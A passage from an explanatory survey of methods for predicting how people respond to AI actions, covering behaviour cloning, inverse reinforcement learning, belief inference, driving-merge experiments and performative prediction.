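Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, later replaced the hand-written rules with language models that play the game. With enough of these players, a predictor trained only on their data was more accurate than one trained on data from 110 people, but its probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely. This matters when an AI weighs a 60% chance of one response against a 70% chance of another. Training on both kinds of data gave the best accuracy and the most reliable probabilities. The generated players were less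 useful when they could remember only the last one or two rounds, which fits the idea that people respond to a bot's record as well as to its latest message.

### Imitating people in the cooking game

Many predictors contain much less about the AI than the hotel predictor does. A well-known example is in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), for which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in pots, and score points together for each soup they deliver. The researchers recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They fitted a small network, again by maximum likelihood, to predict which of six actions a person takes next. This method is called *behaviour cloning*, or imitation.

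The network's inputs describe the current state of the kitchen, including where the other cook is standing. They contain no history and nothing about the other cook's policy, so the network makes the same forecast for two AI partners standing in the same place in otherwise identical kitchens, even if one always gives way and the other never does. The records all come from people playing with people, so they contain no responses to an AI.

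Carroll and colleagues trained an AI cook by reinforcement learning in a kitchen where the imitation model controlled the other cook. They compared it with agents that had practised with copies of themselves or with a small population of other AI agents. In a study with 60 people, the agent that had practised with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than both alternatives. This result excludes 41 games in which people did nothing, the recording was incomplete, or people were mainly testing the agent's limits. With those games included, the advantage over the agent that had practised with copies of itself fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

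Even a crude predictor was therefore better than assuming that people play like the AI. But it predicted people poorly in two of the five kitchens, where the agent's advantage was smaller. Some AI partners kept to a particular route to the serving counter, and people learned during the game to stay out of the way. The imitation model couldn't learn to do this, so agents that practised with it couldn't discover that people would adapt. Carroll and colleagues also warned that reinforcement learning will exploit a model's errors in unfamiliar situations. They suggested regularly collecting new games between people and the current agent, and refitting the model to them.

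Much of the later work dropped human records from training. Instead, an agent practised with a large, varied population of AI partners, in the hope that some would resemble people. Researchers still use imitation models as stand-ins for people in tests. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) evaluated its agent partly with a model fitted to games between people, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, built their stand-in from the 2019 recordings. A high score with such a stand-in shows only that an agent can work with someone who treats it like another person and never adjusts to it, so tests with real people are still necessary.

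### Learned summaries of a partner's strategy

A predictor that takes history into account has to summarise it. The hotel study did this partly by hand, with inputs such as the points scored so far. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) had a network learn the summary. Their method suits an AI that meets the same partner repeatedly, when the partner keeps one strategy during each encounter but may change it before the next.

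One network, the *encoder*, reads what the AI saw, did and earned in the previous encounter, and turns this into a list of eight numbers, z. A second network, the *decoder*, uses z to predict the current encounter. If sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the AI's action, rₜ its reward, and τ the record of the previous encounter, the two networks together maximise the sum of

log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τ).

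The training data has no labels for the partner's strategies, so the encoder must put into z whatever information from the last encounter helps predict this one. Xie and colleagues describe z as a strategy or high-level intention, but nothing in the method requires it to represent a goal or a belief, so this is still a direct predictor. The model receives the AI's behaviour both as the current action and through τ, so it can learn that the AI's actions in one encounter change how the partner acts in the next.

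They tested this on a robot that blocked shots in air hockey. Its opponent, another robot, always aimed away from the spot where the last block had happened. A robot that learned without the summary blocked 44% of shots, mostly by guarding one side. A robot that used the summary both to anticipate its opponent's shots and to steer future ones blocked 91%. This steering version was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed against less precise human shots. Instead, a human expert who also aimed away from the last block played the robot without the summary and a version that used the summary only to anticipate shots. The first blocked 18 of 40 shots and the second blocked 29 of 40. This is encouraging, but it involved one person using the kind of strategy that the robot had trained against.

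Later versions addressed the narrow training. The encoder in *RILI* (2022) reads the last several encounters and trains with partners that each change strategy in their own way. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) uses the same encoder-decoder design to steer a partner towards strategies that are better for the AI.

A partner may also change strategy during an encounter. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) addresses this in a harder version of the cooking game. The researchers trained a network to predict the next few actions of many AI players from a learned summary of each one's play, then grouped the summaries into clusters that represent types of partner. During a game, each cluster predicts the new partner's next action, and clusters that predict well gain weight. Suppose two clusters have equal weight and assigned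 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the move the partner made. In the simplest version of the update, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The method then divides a small part of the total weight, say a tenth, equally among the clusters, which gives 0.725 and 0.275. This keeps every cluster's weight above zero, so the agent can adapt quickly if the partner changes strategy.

The agent trained without any human data, and it achieved significantly higher team scores with 119 people than two alternatives did. However, its types all come from AI players, and the researchers acknowledge that it can only generalise to partners who behave similarly. It also detects a change of strategy only after the partner has begun to act differently. Unlike the air-hockey model, it does not predict that its own behaviour will cause the change.

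A direct predictor can adapt to an individual without a learned list of types. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) gives a supervised model many games by other players and a few by the player in question. The model predicted responses better than a language model prompted with the same few games. However, the players were AI agents, and the method has yet to show the same advantage with people.

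Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with varied partners in varied kitchens. The network learns to compress the game so far into a summary, which it uses to choose its own action and to predict the next state of the kitchen. Predicting that state correctly requires predicting the partner's move. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with unfamiliar AI partners. In games with 73 people, the full agent scored higher than five alternatives in kitchens it had not trained in. Although it had trained only with AI partners, it predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who played well.

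The summary mainly tracks how skilled the partner is, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues say that it doesn't capture what a particular partner intends to do next. The prediction also takes the AI's own action as an input, but it isn't a response map, because both cooks move at the same moment and the partner can't yet be responding to the AI's move. To compare two actions by the responses they would draw, the agent would have to run its predictions forward several steps, but this system uses the prediction task only to improve the summary.

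## Predicting through inferred goals and beliefs

Suppose the travel agent in the hotel game could also promise half a point to anyone it sent to a bad hotel. The records contain no responses to such a promise, so the direct predictor would have no relevant data. A mental-state model could still make a forecast, because it assumes that players want points, and the promise makes booking less risky.

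### Noisily rational choice

A navigation app offers a driver two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and costs $2 in tolls, while route B takes 40 minutes and is free. Suppose this driver's reward R for a route is 5 points for arriving, minus 0.1 for each minute and 0.5 for each dollar. Route A is then worth 2 and route B is worth 1. A perfectly rational driver would take A every time. Real people are less consistent, so the usual model makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability of choosing option a is

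P(a) = exp(b R(a)) / Σ exp(b R(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are completely random when b is zero and become perfectly consistent as b goes to infinity, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. With b = 1, the driver takes route A 73% of the time, and with b = 3, 95%. AI researchers call this model noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

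Now the app adds route C, which takes 30 minutes and costs $1. The driver has never seen it, but the same weights give it a reward of 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. With b = 1, the model predicts these shares:

| Route | R | exp(R) | Share of two routes | Share of three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 73% | 51% |
| C | 1.5 | 4.48 | – | 31% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 27% | 19% |

A table of the driver's past choices between A and B contains nothing about C. A direct predictor that took times and tolls as inputs could estimate how likely the driver is to choose C, but only if its records covered enough different routes and sets of options.

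The model gets this reach from a strong assumption that route A stays 2.7 times as popular as route B whatever other routes are offered, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails when options are nearly identical. If the app listed route A twice under different names, the model would forecast 42% for each copy and cut B's share from 27% to 16%. A real driver would more likely treat the two copies as one route and choose B as often as before.

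There are two common justifications for the formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for people who always choose what is best for them, but for reasons an observer can only partly see. The driver may take B today because it passes a bakery. If these hidden reasons add an independent random amount to each option's reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exactly the probabilities that the formula gives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead starts from a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall, and the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing more about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller b.

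Both derivations give the same forecasts, but under the first the driver had a good reason to choose B, while under the second choosing B was a mistake that a helpful app might try to prevent.

### Inferring rewards and solving again

In the example, the driver's weights were known. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates them from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out this problem for decisions that unfold over many steps. In the noisily rational version, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals b times the difference between their rewards. If a driver chooses A 73% of the time and B 27%, the difference is 1 if b is 1, but 2 if b is 0.5, so analysts usually fix one of the two numbers. They also need records of other trips, with different combinations of time and toll, to work out how much of the difference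 comes from each.

The usual fitting procedure is maximum likelihood, as for the hotel predictor. The difference is that the adjustable numbers are now weights in a reward function, and the model has to work out what someone with those weights would do. When choices have later consequences, people weigh more than the immediate reward. The model therefore replaces R(a) with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

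Here r is the immediate reward in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of being in that state, and β, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about the future. V depends on the Q-values of later choices, so the program has to solve for all of them together. In the standard method that Rawat and Rust describe, the program starts with trial weights, solves for Q, calculates the probability of the recorded actions, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. It repeats the last three steps until the fit stops improving.

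To forecast the response to a new AI action, the designers keep the estimated weights, change the options or their consequences, and solve for Q again. Repeating this for each assigned action gives an estimate of the response map. Solving repeatedly takes a lot of computation when there are many possible states, but engineers have made it work at large scale. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

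Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. This ambiguity affects forecasting as well as interpretation, because reward functions that fit the recorded behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the consequences of actions change.

### Adding what the person believes

People act on what they think will happen, which may be wrong, so the model calculates each option's reward from the person's beliefs rather than the facts. Suppose route C crosses a bridge that is open today, but the driver thinks there is a 50% chance that it is closed. If it were closed, a detour would lengthen the trip to 50 minutes and lower the reward to −0.5. The driver's expected reward for C is therefore 0.5, halfway between 1.5 (open) and −0.5 (closed), and C's predicted share falls from 31% to 14%.

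A driver who knows that the bridge is open but dislikes crossing it might also give C a reward of 0.5, and would then make the same choices as the first driver. But if the app tells both drivers that the bridge is open and the first driver believes it, C's share of the first driver's choices should rise to 31%, while the second driver's choices should stay the same.

The app can estimate a driver's beliefs by treating each choice as evidence. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes the method for a robot that is unsure of someone's goals. The robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the app has ruled out dislike and starts with equal odds that a driver is worried about the bridge or knows it is open. A worried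 driver passes over C 86% of the time and an informed driver 69%. If the driver passes over C once, the probability of worry rises from 50% to 55%. After five times in a row, it reaches 75%.

That calculation depended heavily on ruling out dislike. Economists often make the opposite simplification, assuming that people's beliefs are correct and estimating only the rewards. Sometimes the rewards are obvious and the beliefs have to be estimated. Rawat and Rust mention a study that estimated how professional tennis players think the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win, although they also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

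### What the person expects the AI to do

Some of the beliefs that matter are about the AI itself. For example, a driver may be in a lane that an automated car is trying to enter. Keeping speed is worth 2 to the driver if the automated car waits and −4 if it moves in. Braking is worth 0 either way. If the driver thinks there is a one in six chance that the car will move in, keeping speed has an expected reward of 1, and the model with b = 1 predicts that the driver will do so 73% of the time. If the driver thinks the chance is one in two, the expected reward is −1 and the prediction drops to 27%. The driver's goals are the same in both cases, so the prediction changes only because the driver expects something different from the car. The car can influence that expectation by signalling or edging towards the line.

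The driver's expectation may in turn depend on what the driver thinks the car predicts. If the car predicts that the driver will brake, it will move in, so a driver who knows this has reason to brake. If the car predicts that the driver will keep going, it will wait, so a driver who knows this has reason to keep going. Both outcomes are self-consistent, and further reasoning does not settle which will occur. Dragan objects to modelling people as if they solved the whole interaction as a game because the game can have more than one solution, the computation is intractable, and people do not make everyday decisions this way.

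The simplest way to stop the regress is to assume that both sides want the same thing. The robot then calculates the best joint plan, as if it controlled the person too, and recalculates it whenever the person departs from it. Dragan reports a test in which 234 people shared a route-planning task with a simulated robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot revised its plan than when it kept the original.

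A robot can also assume that the person plans only the next step. When someone takes an object from a robot, they tend to choose the grip that is most comfortable at the time, even if they will have to twist their arm to put the object down. Dragan's robot predicts this and holds the object so that the comfortable grip also works well for putting it down.

Neither assumption suits traffic, where drivers have their own destinations and need to look ahead. Dragan and her colleagues used a model like the one in Swamy and colleagues' study, in which the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. In a driving simulator, a car that planned with this model earned significantly more of its own reward than one that treated people as moving obstacles. The model assumes that the driver can respond to the car's entire plan, which is the same unrealistic foresight that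 Tang and colleagues found in conditional forecasts. The car replans after each action, which limits how much it relies on the later part of the forecast.

Behavioural economists often use a fixed number of rounds of reasoning, an approach called level-k. A level-0 person ignores the other side, a level-1 person responds to someone at level 0, and so on up to a chosen level.

Any of these shortcuts can make a model easy to compute without making it accurate. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the human model from an early driving controller and tested it on real highway data. Only 40% of its predictions showed the correct kind of manoeuvre.

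### Estimating particular limits

Using a single number b treats mistakes as random slips, but many mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who forgot where they left their phone will search the wrong rooms in a sensible order. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, handle such patterns by applying the noise to a person's whole policy instead of to each action, so that someone who starts out making one kind of mistake tends to keep making it. In their experiments, this predicted human behaviour better than ordinary noisy rationality. The ordinary rule also leaves out learning, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) pairs it with a reward estimate that becomes more accurate as the person gains experience.

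Other researchers try to identify the limit that causes the mistakes. They often call this *inverse planning*, because they infer both the goal and the planning process from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention. In its model, a driver first decides which objects to think about, then plans as if the rest did not exist. The model applies a small penalty for each object considered, so the driver tends to leave out those that would not change the plan. Weights represent biases towards noticing or ignoring particular things, such as a habit of overlooking ice.

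The researchers tried to recover these weights from 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but the bias about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. A second test used about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers, in ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings. The method also recovered these drivers' biases about the relative motion of other vehicles.

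Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could account for inattention by treating it as an unusual preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. The ordinary method, which could add a reward for driving on ice, produced a driver who crossed the first patch, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The attention model fitted the behaviour much better, but the researchers had chosen this scenario to show the difference and had used the attention model to generate the behaviour. They tested neither model on human drivers.

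In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) studied false beliefs caused by forgetting. A simulated user in a small maze has to look at an object in one room, then walk to the matching object at the end of a corridor. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of losing each memory of the object. The user acts sensibly on its remaining memories, so a moderately forgetful user lingers to look again, and a more forgetful one walks back to check.

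The program observes the user's moves and tracks many guesses about how fast the user forgets and what they currently remember, giving more weight to guesses under which the latest move was likely. After 100 steps, its estimate of the forgetting rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by less than 0.01 on average. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful which way to go. But the program was given the exact form of the forgetting and the layout of the maze. Zhu and colleagues reported how well it recovered the forgetting rate, not how well it predicted the next move, and they had no human data.

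There is evidence from real people for a third limit, how far ahead someone plans. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway game. Their model has one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead. A further network estimates from the current situation how much weight each planner should get. They compared this model with standard inverse reinforcement learning and with direct imitation, on episodes that they had kept out of the training data:

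| Model | Next action correct, crossing | Next action correct, highway | Gap in success rate, crossing | Gap in success rate, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% | 28.0 points | 12.3 points |
| With variable foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% | 17.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Direct imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% | 19.0 points | 14.1 points |

The last two columns compare how often each participant succeeded with how often the model succeeded when it played the game itself. Success meant getting across the road or overtaking every car. Allowing for limited foresight made the mental-state model much better at predicting actions. Direct imitation, which the researchers had fitted to that task, predicted them better still, but the foresight model came slightly closer to people's success rates. The games and players were the same in training and testing,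 so the comparison did not show how well the models handle new conditions.

The estimates of foresight need careful interpretation. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model for the highway game from different random starts, its estimates of how a player's foresight changed near another car had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs.

Limits on planning and attention show up only in situations where they change what a person does. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) therefore proposes choosing test situations in advance, based on how much they would reveal about these limits. For example, an app could learn little about a driver's foresight from a road with no turnings.

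### Parts that can be reused and checked

The main argument for mental-state models is that they separate goals from beliefs, which can change independently. If a bridge closes, a driver's beliefs and options change, but presumably not their dislike of tolls. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A direct predictor blends goals, beliefs and habits into one fitted function, so its designers can't replace one and keep the others.

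The economist Daniel McFadden tested this argument in the 1970s, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters, estimated how they weighed features of a trip such as cost and waiting time, and calculated how many would choose the new train. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that the model forecast a 6.3% share of journeys to work, compared with about 15% in the official forecast. When the team interviewed the same people again in 1975, the share was 6.2%. The model's forecasts for existing options were less accurate. It predicted 14.9% for buses, against an actual 12.2%, and 55.8% for driving alone, against 59.9%.

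McFadden says in the ACCESS Magazine article that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of reaching the train by car or bus. The predicted total was correct because the errors partly cancelled out, which might not have happened in another city. Because willingness to walk was a separate part of the model, the team could compare it with what commuters did and find the mistake.

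People can also check the goals and beliefs that a model attributes to them. If a navigation app predicts that a driver will avoid route C because the driver thinks the bridge is closed, it can prompt the driver to confirm that belief. The driver may say no, and explain that a child in the back seat gets carsick on the bends. The app can then correct the reason for its prediction and avoid offering another route with similar bends.

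## How much data each approach needs and what wrong assumptions cost

A mental-state model should need less data if its assumptions about people are correct, and be less accurate if they are false. Swamy and colleagues tried to measure both effects in their driving simulation, where every "human" driver was a program. This let them control exactly how false the assumptions were, but it also means that the experiment isn't direct evidence of how well either method predicts real drivers.

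### Merging in front of a simulated driver

A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and the simulated driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot earns reward for making progress and loses it for colliding, straying over lane lines or leaving the road. Its best plan is to pull into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. It would make less progress if it waited for the driver to pass.

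The driver program behaves exactly as the mental-state model assumes. At every step, it uses the robot's plan to look five steps ahead and picks the manoeuvre with the best weighted total of the considerations in the model. The model therefore only has to estimate the weights, which makes the first comparison the best possible case for the mental-state model.

| Method | Source of the data | Outcome |
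|---|---|---|
| Mental-state model | Off-policy: the robot drives near the driver at constant speed | Merged ahead of the driver, with the least data |
| Direct predictor, off-policy | The same | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Direct predictor, on-policy | The robot's own drives, with repeated refitting | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Direct predictor, idealised exploration | On-policy data mixed with drives that follow the best plan | Matched the mental-state model's reward with about ten times the data |
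| Trial and error | The robot's own drives | Much lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The mental-state model did better than the direct predictor even before either had data on the driver reacting to another car. The researchers first fitted both models to a driver alone on the road. The mental-state model already included a term for keeping clear of other cars, and the term's weight stayed above zero after this fit, so the model predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot moved in. The direct predictor, a neural network, made almost the same prediction whatever the robot planned, because its data contained no robot. A robot using that prediction would let the driver pass.

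The off-policy records contained reactions, but only mild ones. Unlike the network, the mental-state model could extrapolate from these to the stronger reaction a merge would cause, because the same weight governs both.

On-policy data didn't help either. The robot began by letting the driver pass, so the new data covered only what happens when a robot does that. With the refitted network, the robot let the driver pass again. The network's forecasts could be accurate about everything that happened and still be wrong about how the driver would respond if the robot didn't let them pass.

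To get out of this loop, the researchers computed the best plan against the true driver program, which no real designer would have. They had the robot carry out that plan from various starting positions and mixed those records with on-policy data. They justify this "idealised exploration" by pointing out that records of people driving among people may sometimes contain the same manoeuvres. The paper is not quite consistent about how well this worked. According to the main text, the direct predictor reached the mental-state model's performance, but according to a caption, the robot on average still waited for the driver to pass before merging.

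A mental-state model could fail in the same way. Swamy and colleagues write that theirs would have done no better than the failed direct predictors if it had started differently and the off-policy data had contained no reactions to the robot. Even on-policy data might not have corrected it.

Trial and error did poorly only partly because it lacked a model of the driver. It also had to discover how cars move, whereas the other methods could plan using the equations for this. And the merge needs precise steering, which random variation seldom produces.

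### Errors that grow and errors that stay hidden

A predictor with a good test score can still mislead a planner, because a forecast of several steps builds on its own earlier steps. Suppose a driver stays in the left lane of a two-lane road, and at each step a predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly forecasting a lane change. If it receives the driver's true position at every step, it gets 0.2 steps wrong on average out of 20. If it has to continue from its own last forecast, one false lane change leaves the forecast in the wrong lane until a second one reverses it. The average rises to 1.9 wrong steps out of 20 and 6.4 out of 40.

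Researchers call this *compounding error*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit: a program that imitates an expert, and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting by itself. With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, the limit is 4 mistakes. The limit grows with the square of T because each step is a chance to go wrong, and one error can spoil all the steps that follow. Where it is possible to recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes can grow only in proportion to T.

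Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the data and refits. A team predicting people can do something similar by letting the AI act and recording how people respond. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the squared growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert along the way.

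Planning adds another problem: a planner tends to choose actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, as Carroll and colleagues warned in the cooking game. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes this problem for models of physical systems, such as helicopters. On-policy data can correct such errors. If the network had wrongly forecast that an unyielding driver would brake, the robot would have tried to merge, and the next batch of records would have shown the mistake. In the merge task, however, the network was too pessimistic, so the robot avoided merging and never collected the evidence that would have changed the forecast.

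Ross and Bagnell therefore take half of each new batch of data from the current policy and half from a separate source of exploration, ideally one close to what a good policy would do. They prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy whose situations the exploration source covers well, provided that some model of the chosen form fits all the data with low error. The even split matters because, if exploration makes up only a small part of the data, fitting can make the model less accurate there to improve it on the rest. In their helicopter simulations, an earlier method that used an expert's flights only in the first round improved for a while and then levelled off. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' finding that a mix of idealised and on-policy data worked better than idealised data alone.

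### When the assumptions about the driver are false

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver program but not the mental-state model. Some changes affected how the driver plans. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one planned a single step ahead instead of five, and one swerved away as soon as the robot angled slightly towards its lane. Other changes affected what the driver wants or can do. One disliked having a car in its blind spot, one had a differently shaped comfort zone around other cars, and one could accelerate and steer only half as hard. A "panicking" driver was slow and stopped if another car came within two car lengths behind it. An "aggressive" driver tried to get in front of the robot.

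The direct predictor had idealised exploration wherever possible in these runs, so the runs don't repeat the earlier failure to explore. The mental-state model still did better at first with every driver. As its data grew, the direct predictor caught up in most cases but did not overtake the mental-state model, which surprised the researchers. In a few cases, more data did not improve the robot's reward.

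The mental-state model's false assumption helped because the robot plans only a short way ahead. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than it did, so the robot merged. With an accurate prediction, merging would have looked like a poor choice, because its main benefit came later than the few steps the planner considers. Over the whole drive, merging scored higher than holding back.

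Other false assumptions did no harm because they made the task easier. The driver that planned only one step ahead, the one with weaker controls and the one that panicked all tended to be slower, which left more room to merge. The robot with the mental-state model could take advantage of this using only what it had learned from a driver alone on the road.

These runs therefore measure how much reward a robot earned with each model, and ranking the models by accuracy could give a different order. They are not evidence that mental-state models are robust in general. A planner that looked further ahead would have gained less from the overoptimistic forecast, and on a real road a robot that relies on aggressive drivers to yield is dangerous. Swamy and colleagues expect that, averaged over many tasks, direct predictors would eventually do better if they had enough data of the right kind. They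 also report that the mental-state model did better when the driver changed after the model was fitted.

### The earlier version reached a different conclusion

In the first version of the paper, from January 2019, Swamy and colleagues used a different task. The robot started behind the driver and weighted progress ten times as heavily as the driver did. Its best plan was to come up close and edge past while the driver moved aside.

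The off-policy direct predictor failed here too, but the on-policy one almost matched the mental-state model when given about a hundred times as much data. False assumptions also hurt the mental-state model more clearly here. With the driver that planned one step ahead, the mental-state model stopped improving after about 250 samples. The direct predictor overtook it at about 500 and settled at a much higher reward at around 1,000. With the panicking driver, the robot using the direct predictor learned to change lanes and pass at full speed, while the one using the mental-state model barely got round the stopped car. According to the abstract, black-box approaches "eventually dominate" with enough interaction data.

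The researchers changed the task because they realised it hardly tested prediction. Most wrong forecasts had the driver moving out of the robot's lane, and these still led to the right plan. The old task probably also made exploration easy. A robot trying to drive fast will get close to a slower car whatever it predicts the driver will do, so it will soon collect records of drivers moving aside. In the new task, a robot that predicted no reaction from drivers had no reason to try the manoeuvre that would have made them react.

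In both versions, the mental-state model needed the least data, and the direct predictor failed with off-policy data alone. Moving the robot from behind the driver to in front changed whether on-policy data were enough and which method did better under false assumptions. The figures of ten and a hundred times the data are also specific to their tasks and don't measure how much data assumptions save in general.

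### Comparisons using real people

Real people do not follow any researcher's formula, so the best case in the driving simulation never arises with them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* compared several models on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked with each other. The ordinary noisily rational model, with the game's true scoring rule as its reward, predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. A behaviour-cloning model fitted to other people's games did far better.

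The paper's own mental-state model, which applies the noise to a person's whole policy, did nearly as well as behaviour cloning. Suppose someone has walked to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. The ordinary model still forecasts B on the fifth day, while the new model forecasts A because it shifts towards policies that match what the person has done. In the cooking game, the new model adapted to each player in less than three minutes of play and needed no human data beforehand.

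This is a large reduction in data, but it depended on knowing the reward, which came from the game's scoring rule. The researchers also tested whether practising with the new model made agents better teammates, but only with a simulated partner. These agents did better than those that practised with the ordinary model and came close to those that practised with a behaviour-cloning model.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that doesn't know the design helps someone build a house. Training the assistant required a model of the builder, so the researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions. The person worked alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player as helper in the other half. Every model of the builder received the design as an input. The table shows how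 well some of them predicted people working alone, and how much of a house each completed in ten minutes playing by itself.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained by trial and error | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
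| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual action. If these are natural logarithms, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The two reward-seeking models built much faster than people do and were nearly useless for predicting what people did. Training on eighteen sessions of data was enough to beat them easily.

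Behaviour cloning predicted the next action best, but by itself it built only half as much as people did. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. Their preferred model searches ahead for actions that advance the building but stays close to what the cloned model would do. It was slightly less accurate at predicting single actions but came much closer to people's pace over a whole session.

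Assistants that trained with this hybrid also did best overall when paired with the other models of the builder. The researchers then tested one of these assistants with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses than when working alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated the expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. No assistant in the test with people had trained with plain behaviour cloning as its model of the builder, so the study doesn't show how much the hybrid contributed to that result.

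Both studies suggest that the choice of assumptions matters more than whether a model has any. On the same recordings of the cooking game, one mental-state model did no better than chance, while another did nearly as well as a model fitted to human play. Neither study repeats this comparison in the driving experiment, where each method had to predict a response missing from its data.

### A bound on the cost of a wrong model

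Research on *performative prediction* also treats the trade-off mathematically. This field studies predictive models whose use changes what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route after a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, that route becomes congested and the forecast is wrong.

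Let θ stand for the settings of whatever the designers deploy, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss when the outcome is z, the *performative risk* PR(θ) is the average loss over outcomes drawn from D(θ). D serves as the response map, but for whole policies instead of single actions. A setting is *optimal* if no other has a lower performative risk. It is *stable* if no other setting would have a lower average loss on the data that the deployed setting produces. Repeated retraining can reach a stable setting, but that setting may be far from optimal. The robot that kept letting the driver pass was in much the same position, because nothing in its data favoured a change. The designers can check that a setting is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal they need to know how people would respond to every alternative.

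*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) illustrates this with a biased coin. A forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the announcement affects the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If μ and η are both 0.1, a forecaster who keeps updating θ to match the observed share of heads settles at 0.595, where the forecast is exactly right. The average loss is lowest when θ is 0.634. The coin then lands heads 60.4% of the time, so the forecast is slightly too high, but the coin is also more predictable, which more than offsets the error.

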